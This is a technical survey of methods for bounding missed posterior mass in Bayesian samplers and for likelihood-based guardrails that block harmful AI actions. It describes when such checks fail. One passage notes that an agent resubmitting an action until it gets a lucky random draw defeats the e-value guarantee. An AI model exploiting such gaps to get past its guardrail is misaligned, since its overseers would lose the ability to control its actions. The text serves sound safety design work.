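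Rejection sampling is a simpler way to get exact samples. It draws a theory from the prior and accepts it with probability equal to its likelihood. For the patch, this takes about 1,000 attempts per exact sample, so the 332 samples that the company needs would take about 332,000 attempts. In general, each exact sample takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is impractical for a long record. If provably no theory has a likelihood above M, dividing every acceptance probability by M reduces the average to M/Z attempts.

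### Two-sided bounds for language models and neural samplers

Rejection sampling is practical for some questions about language models. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) considers the texts a model would write given some condition, such as a classifier labeling a story toxic. The model's ordinary output distribution is the prior, the condition is the likelihood, and Z is the probability of meeting the condition. The paper proves that sequential Monte Carlo gives an upper bound on ln Z, on average, if one of its texts is an exact posterior sample.

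One experiment used a small story-writing model and counted only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Plain importance sampling generally found no such story and gave a useless lower bound. Adding a learned function that predicts how an unfinished story will turn out made both bounds tight, with far fewer samples per estimate.

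The paper also used the trick with simulated data. The experimenters had the model generate 25 tokens, then treated the last 10 as data and the first 15 as the unknown to infer. The first 15 are therefore an exact sample from the posterior given the last 10.

With two-sided bounds on Z, one can estimate the KL divergence in both directions and so see whether a fine-tuned model has dropped some kinds of text. On a smoother version of the toxicity task, PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had the lowest divergence from its own output to the target, at 0.98 nats. In the other direction, which penalises missing texts, its divergence was 1.32 nats, against 1.07 for the paper's own method. These comparisons are useful, but if a kind of toxic story makes up 2% of the target, a single exact sample would still miss it 98% of the time.

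*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares neural and other samplers on a shared set of problems. It explains why the usual lower bound, an average of ln w over the sampler's own draws, is insensitive to missing modes, and recommends an upper bound that averages ln w over exact samples. For the sampler that produces D once in 10^12 draws, the lower bound is only 0.02 nats below ln Z, while the upper bound is 0.45 nats above it. But exact samples were available for only five of the paper's twelve targets. For the other seven, including the posteriors for credit, cancer and sonar data, the value of Z was also unknown.

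*Stochastic Variational Inference via Upper Bound* (2019) uses an upper bound of the same type to train samplers on real datasets and reports that this bound is tighter than earlier ones. As with the chi-squared bound, its estimate can be too low when the draws miss a mode.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration uses the same fact about simulated data, but tests the sampler without estimating Z. The analyst draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it and asks the sampler for, say, 99 posterior draws. If the sampler is exact, the original theory is one more draw from the same posterior, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 on any numerical quantity. Over many simulated datasets, the ranks should be spread evenly.

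Suppose a sampler never produces theory D, and the analyst ranks theories by their predicted probability of harm. With D's original prior of 4%, about four datasets in every hundred come from D, and in each of them the true theory ranks above all 99 draws. With an exact sampler, the true theory would rank strictly above all 99 draws at most 1% of the time, so a few hundred datasets should expose the fault. With the narrow D, the omission would cause this in only one dataset in 10,000, which the test can't distinguish from normal behaviour.

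Domke (2021), in *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference*, replaces the ranks with a single number. For each simulated dataset, he takes ln w for the theory that generated it and subtracts ln w for a draw from the sampler. The mean of these differences estimates the Jeffreys divergence between the sampler and the posterior, averaged over simulated data. Because the datasets are independent, an ordinary margin of error is easily calculated. The method needs the sampler's output probabilities, so it suits variational methods better than MCMC.

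His experiments used 100 simulated datasets per model. A set of 100 would include a dataset from the narrow D only 1% of the time, although a single such dataset could add more than 20 nats to the total. A small margin of error would then reflect only the absence of datasets from D.

### From simulated datasets to the real one

An even more direct test for missed mass is to run the sampler on each simulated dataset and check whether the explored set S contains the theory that generated the data. That theory is an exact posterior sample, so the probability that it falls outside S equals the missed mass m averaged over simulated datasets. If S contains the generating theory in all n simulations, the average m is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence.

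Suppose the company wants m to be below 0.009 for at least 99% of datasets. By Markov's inequality, an average m below 0.00009 is enough. Checking this takes about 33,000 simulations, each with a full run of the sampler, which is feasible for a fast trained network. If the company believes that its real record is a typical draw from the prior and the theories in it, this check is a reasonable basis for trusting the sampler.

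But the result applies to datasets in general, and the company has one particular record, which determines whether D forms a separate mode with 2% of the posterior. The sampler may fail on that record even though it succeeds on 99% of datasets.

The average is also weighted by the prior. A 20-bit theory generates about one simulated dataset in a million, so a sampler that always misses it would probably pass a test of 33,000 simulations. That sampler would then fail every time the theory was true. The cautious bounds on harm are meant to hold in such cases.

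Finally, simulated data always come from a theory in the prior, so at least one theory fits them about as well as random variation allows. Real data may have causes that no theory in the prior describes. Several theories may then fit the data badly, each capturing a different part, and the posterior can have separate modes of a kind that rarely appears in simulations. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe results on simulated data as a rough indication of accuracy on real data, not a rigorous guarantee.

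## Bounding or listing the theories the sampler did not visit

A proof about the real record has to account for every theory in the prior, including those no program has examined. Sometimes one argument limits how well a whole region of theories can fit the data, so a program doesn't have to check each one. In other problems, a program can compute the total mass exactly, and subtracting the mass the sampler found gives the missed mass.

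### Unexplored prior times the highest possible likelihood

Let R be the total prior probability of the theories outside the explored set S, and suppose someone has proved that none of them has a likelihood above M. Their combined prior × likelihood is then at most R × M. Adding this to the evidence inside S gives an upper bound on Z, and the 1 − L/U formula becomes

m ≤ R × M / (Z_S + R × M).

R is often easy to find because it equals 1 minus the prior probability of S. Suppose the sampler has found evidence of 10^(−52) and half the prior is unexplored.

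| Proved cap on the likelihood outside S | Most evidence outside S | Certified bound on m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | practically 100% |
| 10^(−50) | 5 × 10^(−51) | 98% |
| 10^(−52) | 5 × 10^(−53) | 33% |
| 10^(−55) | 5 × 10^(−56) | 0.05% |
| 10^(−60) | 5 × 10^(−61) | 0.0000005% |

The sampler has explored the same amount in every row. A cap of 10^(−55) is enough to bound average harm, and a cap of 10^(−60) meets even the tolerance of 10^(−8), although half the prior remains unvisited.

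It is hard to prove a low cap on the likelihood. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Skilling (2006) points out in *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* that each factor in the likelihood can't exceed 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. But a theory reaches this limit only if it predicts every measurement exactly. Because measurements contain noise, even the true theory's log-likelihood falls short of the limit by half a nat per measurement on average. With 1,000 measurements, the cap is about 500 nats above the true theory's log-likelihood, which is a factor of about 10^217 in likelihood.

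A cap that uses the actual data can be much lower. Suppose the servers failed on 20 of 1,000 days. A theory that gives each day the same probability p of a failure has likelihood p^20 × (1 − p)^980, which is highest at p = 0.02, where it is 2.6 × 10^(−43). This maximum caps the likelihood of every theory of that kind, even though there are infinitely many. It doesn't cover theories in which failures cluster on busy days, so that family needs its own cap.

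### Splitting the space

A single cap is wasteful if only a small part of the unexplored prior could come anywhere near it. Take the row with a cap of 10^(−50) and a bound of 98%. Suppose someone shows that all but a millionth of the prior has a likelihood below 10^(−56). The evidence outside S is then at most

10^(−6) × 10^(−50) + 0.5 × 10^(−56) = 1.5 × 10^(−56),

and the bound on m falls from 98% to 0.015%.

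A program can do this with a search called "branch and bound". It keeps a list of pieces, each with a prior probability and a cap, and repeatedly splits the piece with the largest product of the two. When a piece contains only one theory, the program computes that theory's likelihood exactly and adds the theory to S. The analyst can stop at any time and still have a valid bound, and the search saves work because pieces that fit badly need no further splitting.

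*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents GuBPI, a tool that applies this idea to probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program describes a Bayesian model as code that draws random numbers and weights each run by how well it fits the data.

Their main example is a lost pedestrian who starts at a random distance of up to 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km, towards home or away from it, until reaching home. A step counter with an error of about 0.1 km shows a total of 1.1 km. The task is to infer where the walk started.

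GuBPI replaces each random number with an interval. For example, one box of intervals contains all walks that start 0.3 to 0.4 km from home, go 0.2 to 0.3 km further away and then 0.7 to 0.8 km back. These walks all reach home and are 0.9 to 1.1 km long, so their weights are between 0.54 and 3.99. (The weights are probability densities, which can exceed 1.) The prior probability of this box is 0.000083, so it adds between 0.000045 and 0.00033 to the evidence. Narrower intervals bring the two bounds closer together. The tool analyses the code to bound the weights of walks with too many steps to follow individually.

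Summing over all the boxes gives bounds on Z and on any posterior probability that hold with certainty. Beutner and colleagues prove that these bounds can be made arbitrarily tight for a very broad class of programs. On the pedestrian problem, two standard samplers had given clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to prove that one of them, a gradient-based chain in the Pyro package, was wrong. Simulation-based calibration would have needed more than 300 hours to check the same sampler.

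Beutner and colleagues also tried a mixture model with two modes, where chains usually find only one of them. GuBPI produced bounds in 39 seconds for the one-dimensional model but took 4 hours for the two-dimensional one. If a program divides each random number into 100 intervals, two numbers make 10,000 boxes and ten make 10^20. Beutner and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation grows exponentially with dimension, and they recommend the tool mainly for testing samplers on small models.

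### Loops, and the prior that remains

Intervals aren't necessary when every random choice is discrete. In *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024) run each loop a fixed number of times and bound everything after that by the probability that the loop is still running. This is the R × M bound with M = 1.

One of their examples is to infer how many times a die was thrown, given that the throwing stopped at the first 6 and every throw was even. Each possible number of throws acts as a theory. One throw has a prior × likelihood of 1/6 and two throws have 1/18, so the evidence found after two throws is 2/9. Longer sequences can add at most 1/9, the probability that the first two throws are both even and neither is a 6. Z is therefore at most 1/3, and m is at most 1/3. The true values are Z = 1/4 and m = 1/9.

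Each further throw divides the remaining probability by three. After 20 throws, the certified bound on m is about 10^(−9), which would satisfy the cautious tolerance for a theory of 20 bits. Zaiser and colleagues prove that the bounds always converge to the true posterior if the program stops with probability 1.

The die is an easy case because its data are quite probable, with Z = 1/4. With Z = 10^(−52) and a likelihood cap of 1, certifying m below 10^(−8) would require leaving less than 10^(−60) of the prior unexplored. If theories are programs and each extra bit halves the prior, the search would have to cover roughly all programs up to 200 bits long, about 10^60 of them, so long records need a cap below 1.

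Zaiser and colleagues use a sharper method. They look for a factor c below 1 by which each pass through the loop shrinks the distribution, then sum the resulting geometric series to bound all later passes together. For the die, one can do this by hand. Each throw has probability 1/6 of ending the game with a 6 and probability 1/3 of continuing it with an even number. The remaining 1/9 can therefore contribute only 1/9 × 1/6 × 3/2 = 1/36 to the evidence, which brings the bound on m down to the true value of m, 1/9. Their software found such bounds for most of the examples they collected from the literature, but some programs don't have any.

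### Nested sampling and the spike above the last contour

Nested sampling uses the same inequality, but most versions replace the proved cap with a guess. Skilling's method sorts the prior by likelihood:

1. Draw N theories from the prior. These are the "live points".
2. Remove the live point with the lowest likelihood, and replace it with a new draw from the prior, restricted to theories with a higher likelihood.
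3. Repeat step 2. Each replacement shrinks the prior that remains by a factor of about e^(−1/N).

The sampler estimates Z by multiplying each removed point's likelihood by the prior mass that its removal cut off, then adding up the products. If X is the prior mass that remains, the rest of Z is at most X times the highest likelihood anywhere. Skilling recommends using a proved upper bound on the likelihood when one exists. Otherwise, the program stops when X times the highest likelihood among the live points is a small fraction of the Z accumulated so far, and Skilling concedes that there is "no rigorous criterion based on sampling" to justify this.

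This guess is still standard. The manual for *dynesty* (2019), a popular package, gives a default limit of 1% for the remainder when the final live points aren't included, and warns that the program can miss an extremely narrow peak. *unimpeded* (2025), a public collection of runs on cosmological models, describes a version that uses the live points' average likelihood, which is lower still. *Model selection and parameter inference in phylogenetics using Nested Sampling* (2017) says that one can trust such a rule only when the maximum likelihood is known or roughly predictable.

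Suppose a run with 500 live points has accumulated evidence of 10^(−52). The remaining prior probability is 10^(−6), and the best live point has a likelihood of 10^(−48). Their product is 10^(−54), or 1% of the evidence, so the program stops. But suppose the run has missed a spike with a prior probability of 10^(−10) and a likelihood of 10^(−41). The spike contributes 10^(−51) to the evidence, ten times as much as everything found so far, so m, the missed share of the posterior, is 91%. The spike makes up a ten-thousandth of the remaining prior, so even with perfect draws there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 live points is in it.

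With a proved cap of 10^(−40), the program would have to continue until the remaining prior, X, was 10^(−14). Reaching 10^(−6) took about 6,900 replacements, and reaching 10^(−14) would take another 9,200. Long before then, the spike makes up a tenth of the remaining prior and contains dozens of live points. The cap can be very loose, because raising it a millionfold adds only 6,900 replacements. X is itself an estimate, but its error at the end is only about 0.25 nats, and a few hundred extra replacements allow for an error three times as large.

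This calculation assumes that the program can draw from the restricted prior. Martino and Llorente (2026) argue in *Nested Sampling* that doing so can be even harder than sampling from the posterior. Programs usually copy a surviving live point and move it with a short Markov chain. If the chain can't cross between modes, it can't find a mode that contains no live points, and a proven upper bound on the likelihood won't reveal the error.

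A sampler can also lose a mode it has already found. Buchner (2026), in *Mode Collapse in Nested Sampling*, compares this to a gene variant dying out by chance in a small population. Each replacement can move a live point from one mode to another, so the number in each mode follows a random walk, and a mode is lost when its number reaches zero. In the simplest version, a mode that starts with 10 of 500 live points would disappear 98% of the time if the run went on forever. Real runs are finite, and Buchner derives a minimum number of live points that makes such a loss unlikely.

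*Phantom-Conditioned Nested Sampling* (2026) includes a ten-dimensional problem in which a narrow spike holds half the posterior. Many of the 30 runs gave the spike almost no weight, although the runs averaged 32 million likelihood calculations each. The typical error in the log evidence was 0.75, about 15 times the reported uncertainty, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 10% of runs. *Improving Gradient-guided Nested Sampling for Posterior Inference* (2023) found that the usual stopping rule also leads to underestimates of the evidence in high dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the rule ended the run after 5.4 million likelihood calculations, when about 400,000 more would probably have corrected the estimate.

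### When the probabilities already add up to one

Some models give a normalised probability for each item, so the probabilities of all possible items add up to 1. Subtracting the total probability of any list of items from 1 therefore gives exactly the probability of everything not on the list.

This gives the missed mass only if the normalised probabilities are those of the posterior. A trained network's probabilities also add up to 1, but its distribution may differ from the posterior, so the remainder can be zero even when D is missing. The method is sound when the posterior itself has a form that allows exact totals, such as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes the probability of any combination of its variables.

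Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, use the remainder to find the most probable item and prove that no other is much better. Their algorithm, PAC-MAP, needs independent exact draws and the exact probability of each item drawn. It keeps track of the highest probability so far, p̂, and stops as soon as one of these conditions holds:

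- p̂ is at least (1 − ε) times the remainder;
- the number of draws is at least (1 − ε) × ln(1/δ) / p̂.

No unseen item can be more probable than the whole remainder, so stopping on the remainder guarantees an answer within a factor of 1 − ε of the best. Stopping on the number of draws can fail, but with probability at most δ. It fails only if the program stops with p̂ below (1 − ε)b, where b is the probability of the best item. The program must then have made more than ln(1/δ)/b draws without seeing that item, and the chance of this is at most δ.

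For the patch, the first draw from the exact posterior is A 60% of the time. When it is, the remainder is 0.40, so A must be the most probable theory and the program can stop after one draw, even though m is still 40%. PAC-MAP certifies that the program has found the most probable theory, which is a much weaker claim than having found nearly all the probability. To certify m below 0.009, an analyst would have to keep drawing until the remainder was that small. If a million theories were equally probable, this would take about 4.7 million draws and a list of 991,000 theories.

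Shorvon and colleagues distinguish between discovering a good answer and certifying it. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 1,048,576 combinations. If all are equally probable, the first draw is already a best answer, but PAC-MAP may need about 4.8 million draws to certify it with ε = δ = 0.01, more than listing every combination would take. Shorvon and colleagues prove that no other method using only independent random draws can give the same guarantee sooner.

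The number of draws is manageable when one item is much more probable than the rest. Certifying a best item with probability 0.001 takes about 4,600 draws, and certifying one with probability 10^(−8) takes about 460 million. A faster version assumes that combinations close to the best one also have high probability. This can be reasonable, but the assumption has to be proved before the certificate covers isolated spikes.

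The tests of PAC-MAP used models learned from 20 datasets with 16 to 500 variables and allowed up to 2.5 million draws. PAC-MAP usually beat rival methods when the question concerned a fifth of the variables. When it concerned half of them, a heuristic without guarantees tended to do better, and PAC-MAP reached the draw limit more often. For the largest model, half the variables is 250, which have 1.8 × 10^75 possible combinations.

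A run that ends early can still report a weaker guarantee. On one dataset of 100 variables, the program certified an answer within 1% of the best with a failure probability of 1.1%, just short of its target. On another with 294 variables, the failure probability was still 34% even when the answer was allowed to be 25% below the best. PAC-MAP can also certify an answer that another program found, and it improved on the heuristic's answers in 40% of trials. These certificates concern the learned model, so any error in the model's probabilities carries over.

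### Exact totals for small causal networks

Causal graphs are one of the few kinds of theory for which programs can compute Z exactly in realistic cases. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 graphs, but with suitable priors, a graph's prior × likelihood is a product of one factor per variable. Each factor depends only on which arrows point to that variable, so ten variables need 5,120 different factors and twenty need about 10.5 million.

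A program combines the factors by working up from small groups of variables to larger ones. Every graph without loops has at least one variable with no outgoing arrows, so the program can remove it and reuse the result for the rest. The program finds the best graph by keeping the highest product at each stage. To find Z, it adds the products and corrects for graphs that would be counted more than once because they have several such variables. The hidden-spike argument doesn't apply, because a single graph can't have a high product unless its factors are high, and other graphs share those factors.

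Tian, He and Ram (2012), in *Bayesian Model Averaging Using the k-best Bayesian Network Structures*, used exact totals to measure how much a list of the best graphs leaves out. Their program found the graphs that provably score highest, and they divided the sum of these graphs' products by Z.

| Dataset | Variables | Records | Graphs listed | Missed mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 150 | 900 | below 0.05% |
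| Nursery | 9 | 12,960 | 100 | below 0.05% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 10 | 958 | 1,000 | 24% |
| Letter | 17 | 20,000 | 100 | 84% |
| Simulated | 15 | 5,000 | 100 | 99.9997% |
| Zoo | 17 | 101 | 100 | 99.999999% |

On the Nursery data, 100 graphs out of more than 10^15 contain nearly all the posterior probability, and the certificate would be good enough to bound average harm. On the Zoo data, a sampler could find the 100 best graphs and still miss almost all of it, because the many slightly worse graphs together have a hundred million times as much probability as the best ones. A high score for the graphs found is therefore no evidence that m is small.

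Tian and colleagues also use a partial list of graphs to bound the posterior probability of an arrow. If the listed graphs for tic-tac-toe gave a particular arrow a probability of 10%, its true posterior probability would lie between about 8% and 32%. On the simulated data with 5,000 records, the 100 best graphs identified the true arrows almost as well as the full posterior did, despite covering only three millionths of the posterior probability, presumably because the missing graphs resembled the listed ones. But that comparison required calculating the full posterior, so it can't serve as a certificate where that calculation is impossible.

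Exact totals are limited to about 20 variables because time and memory grow exponentially. Listing many graphs is also slow. Finding the best graph for the Zoo data took 22 seconds, and finding the best 100 took 99 minutes. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) describes a program that instead returns every graph whose score is within a chosen fraction of the best. This caps the score of every unlisted graph, but bounding m still requires multiplying that cap by the number of unlisted graphs. With ten variables and equal priors, certifying m below 0.009 would require a cap on each unlisted graph's product of about 2 × 10^(−21) of the evidence found.

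### Counting with a solver, and checking the count

When a formula can describe the theories and their products, a SAT solver can use random parity conditions to count the unexplored part. With its usual settings, ApproxMC, a leading program of this type, adds conditions until fewer than 73 solutions remain. It lists these solutions and doubles their count once for each condition, since each condition removes about half of the solutions. It runs this procedure nine times, with new random conditions each time, and reports the median. The answer is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in at least 80% of runs.

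This guarantee depends on the mathematics being right and on the software having no bugs. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked both in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*. They proved the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. They also changed ApproxMC so that each run produces a certificate, which a separate checker examines.

For each of the nine rounds, the checker confirms that the listed solutions are valid and uses a step-by-step proof from the solver to confirm that no others exist. ApproxMC calls its solver many times while it looks for the right number of conditions, but the certificate needs such a proof only for the final number in each round. The only unchecked assumption in the counting procedure is that the random bits are random.

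Tan and colleagues tried this on 1,896 problems from areas such as probabilistic reasoning, circuit design and planning, limiting each program to 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Stage | Problems completed |
|---|---|
| ApproxMC without certificates | 1,211 |
| ApproxMC with certificates | 1,202 |
| Certificate fully checked | 1,018 |

Producing a certificate therefore takes very little time, but checking it took 4.6 times as long as the count on average. The work also uncovered a bug in the solver that its developers' usual tests couldn't find, a slight bias in how ApproxMC chose its random bits, and minor flaws in the published proof. Newer techniques solve 1,787 of the problems under the same limits, but nobody had certified these techniques when the paper appeared. Other tools produce certificates for exact counts, which have no failure probability.

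To bound m, an analyst can again turn the products into tickets and count those outside S. If S holds ten million tickets and the certified count for the rest is 1,000, the true number outside is at most 1,800 and m is at most 0.018%. A 20% risk of error is far too high for a guardrail. Each round may fail up to about 36% of the time, so reducing the median's risk of error to 1 in 100,000 takes more than 200 rounds instead of nine. If fewer than 73 tickets lie outside S, ApproxMC lists them all, and a proof that there are no others makes the result certain. For the patch, it would find the two tickets of theory D.

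The formula has to contain the entire calculation of prior × likelihood. This is feasible for a network of components that are either working or faulty, with simple rules for how faults spread. If the theories are arbitrary programs, the formula has to describe running every candidate program on the whole record, so it grows with the length of the record and the time the programs take to run.

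## Ruling out theories without knowing the evidence

The cautious bounds on harm use m only to show that the sampler has found the true theory, and a similar bound is possible without m. The guardrail rules out theories by comparing their likelihoods with the evidence found so far, and allows the action if none of the remaining theories predicts too much harm. A sampler that has missed most of the posterior then causes false alarms instead of false reassurance. The drawback is that someone has to prove that no remaining theory, including those no program has visited, predicts harm above the limit.

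### A bar that rises with every theory found

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, p*. That posterior is p* × likelihood / Z, so dividing both sides by p* leaves

likelihood of the truth ≥ δ × Z.

Z is unknown, but the evidence found so far, Z_S, never exceeds it. The likelihood of the true theory is therefore also at least δ × Z_S, so an analyst can eliminate every theory whose likelihood is below that threshold. The risk of ever eliminating the true theory is at most δ, however long the run lasts.

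If the sampler has found evidence of 10^(−50) and δ is 0.01, the elimination method rules out every theory with a likelihood below 10^(−52), whether or not anyone has listed it. If half the prior is unexplored, certifying that m is below 10^(−8), the tolerance for a 20-bit truth, would require proving that no unexplored theory has a likelihood above 2 × 10^(−58). That cap is half a million times lower than the 10^(−52) threshold, and it would also have to cover harmless theories, which the elimination method can ignore.

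Finding another theory increases Z_S and so raises the survival threshold. In the patch example, the threshold is 8 × 10^(−7) with theory C alone and 9.8 × 10^(−6) with A, B and C together. Theory D has a likelihood of 0.0005, far above either threshold, so it survives. Missing D lowers the threshold by only 2%, and a check of every surviving theory will still find it.

The theories used to set the threshold may all be false. The analyst can also choose S after seeing the data, as long as nobody has adjusted the prior to fit that data.

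Elimination also bounds the posterior average. Each eliminated theory has a posterior below δ times its prior, so together they have less than δ of the posterior probability. If every surviving theory assigns harm a probability of 0.001 or less, the posterior average is below 0.001 + δ.

### When the found evidence is only an estimate

If S is a region of parameter values, the analyst may have only a stochastic lower bound on Z_S, for example from annealed importance sampling. The obvious approach is to allow for two separate errors. To keep the total risk at 1%, the analyst sets δ to 0.005 and divides the estimate by 200, which lowers its logarithm by 5.3 nats. The threshold is then 0.000025 times the estimate, 400 times lower than with an exact sum and the full δ of 0.01.

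A direct argument avoids this loss. Take the ratio of Z to the likelihood of the truth, averaged over all the records that the truth could produce. The likelihood cancels, leaving the sum of Z over those records, which is at most 1. An unbiased estimate of Z has the right average for each record, so replacing Z with the estimate still gives an average of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the likelihood of the truth is below δ times the estimate with probability at most δ. For a single decision, using a random estimate instead of Z therefore does not loosen the bound.

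This shortcut doesn't cover a whole run, because each decision needs a new estimate that can fail. Keeping the total risk of failure over 1,000 decisions at 1% means using a δ of 10^(−5) for each, which lowers the threshold by 6.9 nats.

A loss of that size would make a certificate for m useless, but here it only delays ruling out a theory. Suppose theory A is true and each day of records favors A over D by 0.01 nats on average. With δ = 0.01 and a threshold set by A alone, D falls below the threshold after about 440 days. Another 6.9 nats would add 690 days.

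*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a sharper form of Markov's inequality that uses a random number between 0 and 1. The analyst can divide the threshold by this number, which at least doubles the threshold half the time. But the guarantee fails if an agent can resubmit its action until it gets a lucky draw.

### Confidence sequences and universal inference

Statisticians call the surviving theories a confidence sequence, a set that the analyst recomputes after every observation and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, contains the truth at all times. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that the theories whose ratio of prior to posterior is below 1/δ form a confidence sequence. This ratio equals Z divided by the theory's likelihood.

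One of their examples is an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls, where each possible number of green balls is a theory. After 61 draws without replacement, the 95% sets for the two colours no longer overlapped, which showed that there were more green balls than red. They also show that a badly chosen prior makes the sets wider but not invalid.

The paper suggests using MCMC when the posterior has no simple formula. If the chain misses a mode, it overestimates the posteriors of the theories it found. Apart from random error, their ratios of prior to posterior are then too small, so the analyst eliminates too few of them, which is the safer error.

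In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) prove that any variational lower bound on Z also gives a valid confidence sequence. A poor approximation only makes the confidence sets larger. Their results allow each observation to depend on earlier ones through the system's actions, so they cover a guardrail whose decisions affect its own data.

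They also describe a method that needs no estimate of Z. Before each observation, the analyst mixes some theories in any proportions, using only past data. After the observation, the analyst records the probability that the mixture gave to it. The product of these probabilities replaces Z. The theories can come from any sampler, including one that has missed a mode.

The predictions must come before the data. We can't set the bar using only the likelihood of the theory that looks best in hindsight, because a flexible enough class always contains a theory that gives the whole record a probability of 1. The bar would then be δ, which would almost certainly eliminate the true theory. Multiplying the likelihood by the theory's prior fixes this. Theory A alone then gives a bar of 0.01 × 0.0006 = 6 × 10^(−6).

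*Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) applies such sets to bandit problems, where ruling out hypotheses sooner leads to better choices. The sets are nearly as small as those from a common but unproven heuristic. *SLICE* (2026) extends the approach to likelihood-free inference, again by multiplying factors whose average is at most 1 if the theory being tested is true.

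*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gives a related method that splits the data in two. The analyst fits any theory to one half, then eliminates every theory whose likelihood on the other half is less than δ times that of the fitted theory. The paper proves that this keeps the true theory with probability at least 1 − δ for a dataset of any size. The proof needs only Markov's inequality, so the method works for mixture models and other cases where the usual likelihood test has no reliable error rate. However, the set of remaining theories is larger than the standard confidence set. When estimating the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions, its squared radius is about four times that of the standard set.

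A guardrail needs their test for a whole group of theories. The analyst rejects the hypothesis that the true theory is in the group by showing that the group's highest likelihood is below the bar. If that maximum is too hard to compute, it is enough to prove an upper bound on it that is below the bar. For a guardrail, the group is every theory that predicts harm above the limit, so the action can go ahead if even the best-fitting of these theories has a likelihood below the bar.

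All this assumes that the truth is among the theories the check covers. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) stresses that the guarantee of universal inference requires this assumption.

### Why the check needs a floor on the prior

Suppose the servers failed on 20 of 1,000 days. One possible theory assigns probability 1 both to exactly this record and to the patch taking the service offline. No likelihood threshold can eliminate it, because its likelihood is 1. One can write such a theory for any record and any action, so without a further restriction, the highest harm estimate among the surviving theories is always 1 and the bound is useless.

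This theory is implausible because it has a low prior, which elimination doesn't take into account. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 days out of 1,000, so for most such records, a program that reproduces the record needs about 138 bits just to specify the days. One can exclude these theories by assuming that the true theory's prior is at least some floor p. Priors add up to at most 1, so at most 1/p theories can have a prior that high.

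| Assumed floor | Most theories to check | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | about a million | a thousandth of a second |
| 2^(−50) | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 2^(−100) | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |
| 2^(−200) | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^43 years |

Even at one second each, a million theories would take a manageable 12 days on one processor. For a truth of the same length, the test with fresh posterior draws needed about 310 million exact samples, and the plausible set could contain about 54 million theories. A floor of 2^(−200) leaves far too many theories to list. These include theories that memorise this record, since the days take up 138 of the 200 bits and leave 62 for the rest of the program.

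The floor is an assumption about the truth that the data can't confirm. If the true theory takes 25 bits and the floor is 2^(−20), a dangerous action may pass the check without any warning.

Lowering the floor to be safe also admits theories that copy a good theory and differ only about the proposed action. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on such a copy staying plausible, but for a guardrail the copy is a nuisance. For example, "faulty hardware, and the patch causes an outage" has exactly the same likelihood as theory A on records from before the patch, so those records can't eliminate it.

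Suppose the extra clause takes 10 bits and the true theory takes 20. A floor of 2^(−25) then includes the true theory and excludes its copy, which takes 30 bits. But if a 12-bit theory also fits the data well enough to survive, its copy takes only 22 bits, so the floor includes that copy and the guardrail blocks a harmless patch.

Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. In the patch example, the company could try the patch on a duplicate of the system. Theory A and its copy might predict different results there, so the trial could rule one out.

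### Searching the survivors for a harmful theory

When there are too many theories to list, the remaining options are branch and bound, a solver, or a sampled search. The best-developed examples concern decision trees, which sort cases using a series of questions. A "Rashomon set" is the set of all models that fit nearly as well as the best one.

Branch and bound can discard a region of theories if a proved cap puts all their likelihoods below the bar, if none of them predicts harm above the limit, or if all their priors are below the floor. If no regions are left at the end, the program has proved that the action passes.

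*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of pruning to list every near-optimal decision tree. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four, and measurements such as server load can add thousands of possible cut-off points. The program scores a tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf. In one example, a cut-off gives a score of 85 when the limit is 75. Shifting the cut-off past eight cases can lower the score by at most eight, to 77, which is still above the limit, so the program can skip every cut-off within eight cases without trying it.

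If each theory is a tree with a fixed error rate, and the prior shrinks by a fixed factor with each added leaf, this score is a rescaled logarithm of prior × likelihood. Any theory above both the floor and the bar has a prior × likelihood of at least δ × p × Z_S, so a complete list of trees that reach this value contains every theory the guardrail has to check.

The exact version of ArborEnum produces a complete list. An approximate version is typically 270 times faster and finds nearly all the trees, but it can't prove that the trees it misses are harmless. Heile and colleagues also found that the common shortcut of rounding measurements to a few cut-offs can exclude many good trees, so even a complete search using the rounded measurements could miss the harmful one.

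In *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, Bonasera and Pisinger (2026) choose an order quantity that meets its cost targets under every near-optimal tree, without listing the trees. A tree affects the decision only through the past cases it groups with the present one. Their algorithm therefore looks for a group of cases that would break a target, and calculates how well a tree that produces this group can fit the data. On restaurant data, the resulting orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss than the usual ones, and the average cost in the worst 10% of cases was 8.3% lower. A guardrail could search in the same way for the best-fitting tree that predicts too much harm, and compare its likelihood with the bar.

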